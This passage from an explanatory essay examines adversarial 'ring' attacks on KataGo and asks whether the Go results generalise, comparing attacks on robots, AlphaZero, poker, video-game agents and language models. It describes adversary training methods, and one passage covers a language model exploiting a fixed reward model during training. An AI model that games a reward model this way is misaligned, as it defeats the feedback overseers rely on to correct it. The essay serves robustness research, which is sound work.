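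A more direct test would be to penalise an adversary for capturing rings and see what else it finds. Tseng and colleagues report no such experiment, so the failure to find a second deep flaw may only mean that nobody has looked hard for one.

### KataGo since the last published attack

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack, successful or failed, on any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024, so there is no direct evidence that the newer networks are safe.

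Tseng and colleagues did not attack KataGo's strongest design, even in May 2024. That month, KataGo's public training run released the first network of a larger type called b28, which the project described as by far the strongest yet for a given number of visits. The researchers left these networks out because including them would have required adapting their modified copy of KataGo to a newer version of the program.

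Development has continued since then. KataGo's April 2025 release introduced a new format for training data, and KataGo's developers describe version 1.16.5, from May 2026, mainly as bug fixes. In March 2026 an outside contributor released a stronger b28 network, trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a new method. A larger network followed in April, and KataGo's transformer networks came later in the year. The training run's update log, which lists changes up to April 2026, does not mention rings.

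The newest networks have probably trained on many more rings than the networks researchers attacked. The public run had produced about 3.1 billion training samples by the May 2024 network and 4.6 billion by spring 2026. If the share of ring positions stayed the same, the amount of ring data KataGo has generated since December 2022 is now more than double what it was in May 2024. Wu may have changed that share or added new kinds of ring, which would make this estimate wrong.

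Other recent statements don't settle whether defenses remove the flaw. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still describes KataGo as exploitable, but it relies on earlier papers and doesn't test a new attack. Wu's remark to Go Magic about circular groups suggests he doesn't consider the problem solved, but he was speaking about Go programs in general and wasn't reporting a test of the latest networks.

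A new adversary could probably still beat a convolutional KataGo at some superhuman level of search. Up to 2024, researchers found a ring that worked each time they retrained an attack against a newer network. This is less certain for the new transformer networks, because researchers have attacked only one transformer, which was much weaker.

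## Whether the lesson holds outside Go

Tseng and colleagues found that none of the defenses they tested made KataGo robust. They expect developers of other AI systems to find robustness even harder to achieve, because Go should have been one of the easiest places to achieve it. If they are right, the ring attack matters well beyond board games. But Go may be a harder case than it looks, and if so, we can infer much less about other systems from KataGo's losses.

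### The favourable-domain argument

Tseng and colleagues name four advantages that a defender has in Go:

1. Go programs already play far better than any human. When the paper appeared in 2024, image classifiers and language models still struggled to surpass people.
2. The attacker has few options, since the rules allow only a limited number of moves each turn.
3. The game is adversarial by nature and zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A program that learns to win is already training against an opponent, and in principle it doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary strength to become robust.
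4. The defenders knew which attack they had to stop, and people can easily tell a novice how to stop it.

KataGo's defenses failed despite all this. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness in "more open-ended real-world applications will likely be even more challenging".

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. But they also concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If so, their reason for choosing KataGo fails, because a successful attack on it would reveal little about systems that are harder to exploit.

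An argument of this kind works best when the outcome depends on a single quantity. For example, someone who can't lift 20 kilograms can't lift 50. Robustness depends on several things, so a skeptic can accept Go's four advantages and still reject the conclusion if Go also has a serious disadvantage.

### Skill far above human level

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked in 2019 were worse than people at their sports, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo partly to rule out that explanation.

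A skeptic can reply that KataGo's rating measures its play in ordinary games. It may be thousands of points stronger than an amateur there and still have learned nothing about rings, in which case its strength gave the defender no advantage. This is probably correct, but accepting it means giving up the hope that systems will become robust simply by becoming more capable, which the Go experiments were designed to test.

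Another reply is that KataGo's skill is unusually narrow because it learned only Go. A person who takes up Go can already count objects arranged in a circle without counting any of them twice, and an AI system trained on many subjects might bring similar knowledge to the game. No experiment described so far tests this, since all the engines involved learned only Go. Tseng and colleagues recommend measuring robustness in other domains as the leading general-purpose models start to surpass people there.

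### A small set of moves

A Go player chooses each move from at most 361 points and a pass, while someone attacking a language model chooses each word fragment from tens of thousands. There are at most 362¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁵⁶, possible sequences of 100 Go moves, compared with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000.

The second number is vastly larger, but a developer can't check either set of possibilities, so the difference may not matter much in practice. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) gives a more useful comparison, between Go and heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. This form of poker has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and researchers can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against a given strategy. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, so nobody can do the same for KataGo. Each turn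 in Go offers few options, but a game lasts for hundreds of turns, and the attacker can prepare a trap by reacting to every reply. An attacker who submits one altered photograph to an image classifier can't do this.

The robot experiments provide some evidence that a larger attack surface helps attackers. Gleave and colleagues found that humanoid robots were substantially more vulnerable than simulated ants, whose simpler bodies give an opponent fewer dimensions to influence. The humanoid and ant games also differ in other ways, so the number of dimensions may not fully explain the difference in vulnerability.

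### A game of pure opposition

The premise about adversarial games has a mathematical basis. Let v be the result when both sides play perfectly, and let π* be a perfect strategy. Then

u(π*, σ) ≥ v for every opposing strategy σ

where u is the average result for the player using π*. A perfect player therefore has no weakness that an unusual opponent could exploit. AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) makes the same point about a victim that plays a Nash equilibrium. Idealised forms of self-play provably approach such an equilibrium, so one could reasonably hope that KataGo's training had brought it close.

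Image classifiers face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that perfect Go players don't. A classifier may learn that a certain fine texture usually means "cat". Using the texture improves its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can fool it by adding the texture to a picture of a dog. Ignoring the texture makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Tseng and colleagues say that Go has no fundamental trade-off of this kind. A network of limited size may still face one in practice, and KataGo did lose some strength in ordinary games during the nine rounds of attack and defense.

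The skeptic's best reply is that KataGo's training data was unusually uniform, because it came from games against copies of itself. A language model learns from text by millions of people, and a driving system can learn from many drivers on many roads. If varied experience protects a system, Go lacks an important advantage that many open domains have, and the ranking that the argument relies on no longer holds.

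It is less clear how much protection varied training data gives. A small Go network trained on human games also lost most of its games from ring positions. Image classifiers train on photographs from many sources, yet Tseng and colleagues list them alongside language models among the systems that fail catastrophically when attacked. Data collected from ordinary life can be varied and still contain very few of the situations an attacker would choose. So the reply weakens the claim that Go is easier than everything else, but it doesn't give developers in other domains much reason for confidence.

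Zero-sum games also differ from most applications in that every opponent wants the program to fail. Few people have a motive to sabotage a translation program. This difference affects how often a flaw causes harm, but not whether the flaw exists.

### A known target

Developers outside Go often don't know what the next attack will look like, while KataGo's defenders could study hundreds of ring games. Tseng and colleagues' argument therefore depends most on the premise that these defenders failed to generalise from one kind of ring to another. That premise is also the most open to revision, because the defenders used little compute on rings and nobody has published an attack on the newer networks.

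Some AI systems outside Go also have defences that KataGo lacks. KataGo must move or pass on every turn, but a chatbot can decline to answer, and a medical system can refer a case to a doctor. Operators can also watch for users who send many suspicious queries in a row. Gleave has said that recognising adversarial inputs and answering "I don't know" is plausibly a fair bit easier than handling them all correctly, although he considered detection far from solved.

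The ring games are a reason for caution about relying on a program to call for help when its confidence drops. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, so a call triggered by falling confidence would normally have come too late. A useful alarm would have to respond to something other than the program's own estimate of how well it is doing.

### Evidence from other games

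The premises alone can't establish whether Go is typical, so attacks on other game programs are a more direct test. These attacks vary greatly in what the attacker may do. The right-hand column below marks powers that no player has during a game.

| Program under attack | Strength | Attacker's extra powers during play |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | below human level | none |
| DeepMind's AlphaZero replica, playing Go | strong professional or better | none |
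| Older no-limit poker programs | varied | none |
| OpenAI's Dota 2 programs | beat leading professionals | none |
| AlphaStar, playing StarCraft II | beat professionals | none |
| TiZero, playing video-game football | among the best learned agents for that game | chooses the starting position |
| Small poker and grid-game agents | experimental | removes some of the victim's legal actions |

The attackers of the AlphaZero replica and the poker programs could consult the victim's strategy while choosing their moves, much as the KataGo adversary did.

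### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Gleave and colleagues attacked humanoid robots that a team at OpenAI had trained by self-play. The blocker that won without standing up was one of several such adversaries. The adversary in the soccer game also sometimes never stood up, and according to MIT Technology Review, the victims collapsed into a heap or wriggled in circles.

The victims did far better when the researchers hid the adversary from them, which suggests that the adversary had not been winning by physically obstructing them. It produced harmful inputs by moving its own limbs, without any direct control over what the victims saw.

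Gleave and colleagues also found that the adversaries changed the activity inside the victim's network more than normal opponents did. When they trained a victim further against one adversary, it learned to resist that adversary, but the same attack method then produced a new one that beat it. KataGo's developers and attackers later went through the same sequence in Go, a very different game.

This is evidence that the pattern extends beyond Go, but the robots were below human level. They also controlled their joints with continuous signals, and Wang and colleagues note that an adversary in such environments can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A slightly wrong step may make a robot fall, whereas KataGo had to make a series of bad moves to lose. Masking isn't a general remedy, because a Go program that couldn't see its opponent's stones could hardly play.

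Gleave told MIT Technology Review that researchers don't evaluate programs trained by reinforcement learning comprehensively enough. Both the robots and KataGo learned by this method, which works by trial and error. He contrasted it with image classification, where developers normally test a program on pictures that it didn't see in training.

### DeepMind's attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go, chess and shogi. Like the KataGo adversary, this opponent combined a neural network with a search that queried the victim to get its replies.

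Wang and colleagues report that their attack won 90% of Go games against an AlphaZero replica that didn't search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. With both colours played equally often, these rates correspond to exploitabilities of at least 0.80 and 0.30. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

A 65% win rate is much less striking than the 97% against KataGo. It corresponds to an Elo lead of only about 108 points, so a slightly stronger ordinary player could achieve it. There would be stronger evidence that the attacker relied on a flaw if it also lost to a player that AlphaZero beats. The 90% result without search corresponds to a lead of about 382 points, but the victim in those games was weaker.

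Gwern suspects this was another passing glitch because, as he describes it, an earlier draft of the paper attributed the exploit to a glitch in how AlphaZero evaluates passes at the end of the game. If that is the whole explanation, the attack resembles the one that made KataGo pass early, and the objection about unusual rules applies to both.

But KataGo needed far fewer than 800 visits to withstand the pass attack, so the amount of search makes a simple passing error less likely. Perhaps the replica's error took longer to show up, or the attack behind the 65% figure differed from the one in the draft. Complete game records could settle the matter. Gleave asked for them, but the researchers seemed to have moved on to other projects.

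The attack is evidence about a second Go program, but only weak evidence about other games. Timbers and colleagues also demonstrated their method in several games against various programs, including several based on AlphaZero. The method is therefore not specific to Go, but this alone doesn't show that strong programs for other games have flaws as serious as KataGo's.

### Poker and the worst case

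Poker researchers have paid more attention to worst-case opponents than most game programmers have, because a predictable poker player loses money to anyone who notices the pattern. In heads-up limit hold'em, they can calculate how exploitable a strategy is, and by 2015 they had computed one so close to equilibrium that they described the game as solved. A program can therefore be both excellent and robust, at least in a game small enough for this calculation.

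Larger forms of poker are different. Timbers and colleagues describe a method called local best response, which looks a short way ahead and uses the program's known strategy to infer which cards it probably holds. Against one no-limit program, the method won between 496 and 3,763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, depending on which actions the attacker considered. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths, about a fifth of what the program lost at the upper end of this range.

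Programs of that generation calculated their strategies on simplified versions of the game instead of learning them with deep neural networks, so severe hidden weaknesses are not peculiar to Go or to deep learning. But against another program, the same method's results ranged from a loss of 867 thousandths to a gain of only 46. The attack is weak because it looks only a short way ahead, so it may have missed weaknesses in the second program. Differences this large between programs suggest that exploitability depends heavily on how developers build a system. That fits neither the view that only Go is affected nor the view that all strong programs are about equally brittle.

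### StarCraft and Dota 2

People have also found weaknesses in video-game programs by playing them. In August 2017 OpenAI presented a program that beat several leading professionals in one-on-one matches of Dota 2, a fantasy battle game. When OpenAI let other players try it, some of them won with a strange strategy. They attacked the program's minor computer-controlled soldiers just after the soldiers appeared, led dozens of them around the map, and waited for the program's undefended tower to fall.

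This is the closest parallel to the ring attack. The program had learned by playing copies of itself, which had presumably never tried the trick, and players too weak to beat it in a normal game could use the trick. They found it without access to the network. However, OpenAI's program played a heavily restricted version of Dota 2, and its developers regarded it as a step toward the full team game.

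The team version, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play it online for a few days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams shared the 42 wins against it. It had no flaw obvious enough for many teams to find quickly, and a skeptic could cite the thousands of players who failed to find a dependable exploit as evidence of robustness. A systematic search might still have found one, since nobody trained an adversary against it and the public had only a few days. People played against strong Go programs for years before anyone beat them consistently with rings.

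AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, had won all ten of its matches against two professionals before one of them, Grzegorz Komincz, beat it in a live match in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a few soldiers to the edge of its base and withdrew them. Each time, AlphaStar turned its main army back, which gave him time to build a winning force. Any good human player would have left a few defenders behind. But Komincz was an elite player, and the version he beat was a prototype with only a week of training, so this isn't a case of a weak player beating a program that beats champions.

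To address such weaknesses, DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaStar in a league that included "exploiter" programs, whose task was to find flaws in the main players. In 2019 it reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Tseng and colleagues consider such population methods promising for Go. AlphaStar's rating doesn't show that these methods work against dedicated attackers, because opponents on a public ladder mostly play to win ordinary games and rarely meet the same anonymous program.

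### Attackers with powers no player has

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that controls a team in the video game Google Research Football. His method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball and stores difficult situations for each cell. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a stored situation and change it slightly.
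2. Let TiZero play from there, and compare its result with that of a reference program.
3. Keep the new situation if the gap, called regret, is larger than before.

The comparison with a reference program matters because many football positions are bad for any team. If another program does much better from the same position, TiZero has missed something it could have done. One reference is labeled TiZero-048, so it is apparently an earlier version of TiZero. The search found positions where TiZero has measurable regret relative to it. The collection also includes a position in which TiZero commits an offside error.

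MADRID finds many different failures, whereas an adversary in Go tends to settle on the first method that works. But MADRID sets where play begins, which no football player can do, so its results resemble the Go positions with added stones. They show that TiZero has weaknesses across the pitch, but not that an opponent could steer a match into them. Players and the ball move constantly in football, so some of these situations may well arise by accident, which would make them more relevant to ordinary use than rings are in Go.

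The attacker in *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) has even more power, because it removes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. In the largest poker game tested, with 5,531 situations for the victim to learn, an agent's average result fell from −0.09 per hand to −0.63 when actions were removed at random, and to −3.00 when a trained attacker chose them. In a small pursuit game on a grid, removing "up" everywhere made no difference because the victim found another route, but an attacker that chose what to remove separately in each position lowered the victim's average result from +0.70 to −0.58.

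These losses are no evidence of a flaw like KataGo's, because a chess player who could forbid the opponent's best reply would also win easily. The victims were also small experimental programs. Kujur argues that actions can disappear in practice, as when a motor fails or a software service shuts down. The experiments are more relevant to such failures than to the dispute over exploits by ordinary opponents.

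### Beyond games

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe and colleagues, including Tseng and Gleave, tested whether larger language models are harder to attack. They attacked open models of many sizes on classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. When trained on attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to improve. Attackers gained more from additional compute than defenders did in all the models tested, although the trends suggested that defenders of much larger models might eventually have the advantage. The results are evidence that capability alone doesn't bring robustness, but also that defense isn't hopeless. They don't settle the wider argument, because size is only a rough measure of capability, the models were much weaker than the best ones of 2026, and classification is far simpler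 than most tasks people give language models.

Some systems have an attacker even if nobody wants to harm them. When developers train a language model, they often use a second network, called a reward model, to score its answers. The training amounts to a search for answers that score highly, including bad answers that the reward model scores too high. The reward model is in the same position as KataGo during the adversary's training, because it stays fixed for a while and the other network can query it as often as necessary.

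In an exchange with Gleave, one critic accepted that networks lack adversarial robustness but doubted that this would cause serious trouble when a language model is trained against a reward model. The critic argued that people could look at the bad answers, correct the reward model and continue training, so the flaw would require some extra human feedback. Gleave largely agreed about this simple case. He thought that at worst the language model would move from one exploit to the next and be useless, though probably not very dangerous.

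They still disagreed about tasks too complex for people to judge. Repeated correction doesn't help there, because nobody can identify the answers that the reward model wrongly scored highly. The critic expected the methods researchers have proposed for such tasks to have the same tolerance for errors. KataGo's history doesn't clearly favour either side. Its developers could correct it only because the capture of a ring is obvious to everyone, and attackers still found other rings.

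### The objection that everyone already knew

A different criticism is that the KataGo result is true but trivial, because researchers had known for almost a decade that attackers can fool neural networks. A commenter who held roughly this view had worked on a small project in 2018 that found a way to exploit AlphaZero at Connect Four, and had expected the same to be possible in Go.

This criticism is hard to combine with the narrow reading. If everyone knew that all neural networks have such flaws, KataGo's flaw is an instance of a general problem, not a peculiarity of Go. General knowledge about neural networks wouldn't have predicted a flaw peculiar to Go. A person may hold either view, but combining them doesn't strengthen the case against the research.

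It is also doubtful that everyone knew, since some specialists had published reasons to expect the opposite of what critics later called obvious. Wang and colleagues cite Czarnecki and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that real-world games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases, so that loops like those in rock-paper-scissors occur mainly among weaker players. Self-play might then struggle with such loops early in training, but should no longer do so once a program is as strong as KataGo. KataGo's losses to a player that amateurs can beat are a striking exception to this pattern, though it could still hold for nearly all pairs of players.

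The criticism is strongest against the claim that an exploit exists, which is the weakest claim about brittleness, and it applies much less to the measurements. Someone who knew only that neural networks have flaws could not have concluded that an attack could succeed against an AI searching with ten million visits, that a person could learn the attack from game records, or that a few months of training on rings would leave the AI vulnerable to other rings. Developers need this kind of information to decide how much to spend on defense.

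The commenter with the Connect Four project also asked why people didn't seem to care about such results, and whether demonstrations in other settings would change anything. Gleave thought the disagreement might be more about culture than beliefs. He suggested that most machine-learning researchers would accept that adversarial attacks are an unsolved problem, but that they differ on how far to adopt the habits of computer security, where people assume that someone will look for the worst case. How far to adopt those habits can reasonably depend on the system. Someone who uses KataGo to review a club game loses nothing if rings of stones confuse it, but a bank whose trading program has a comparable flaw may lose money every time an attacker exploits it.
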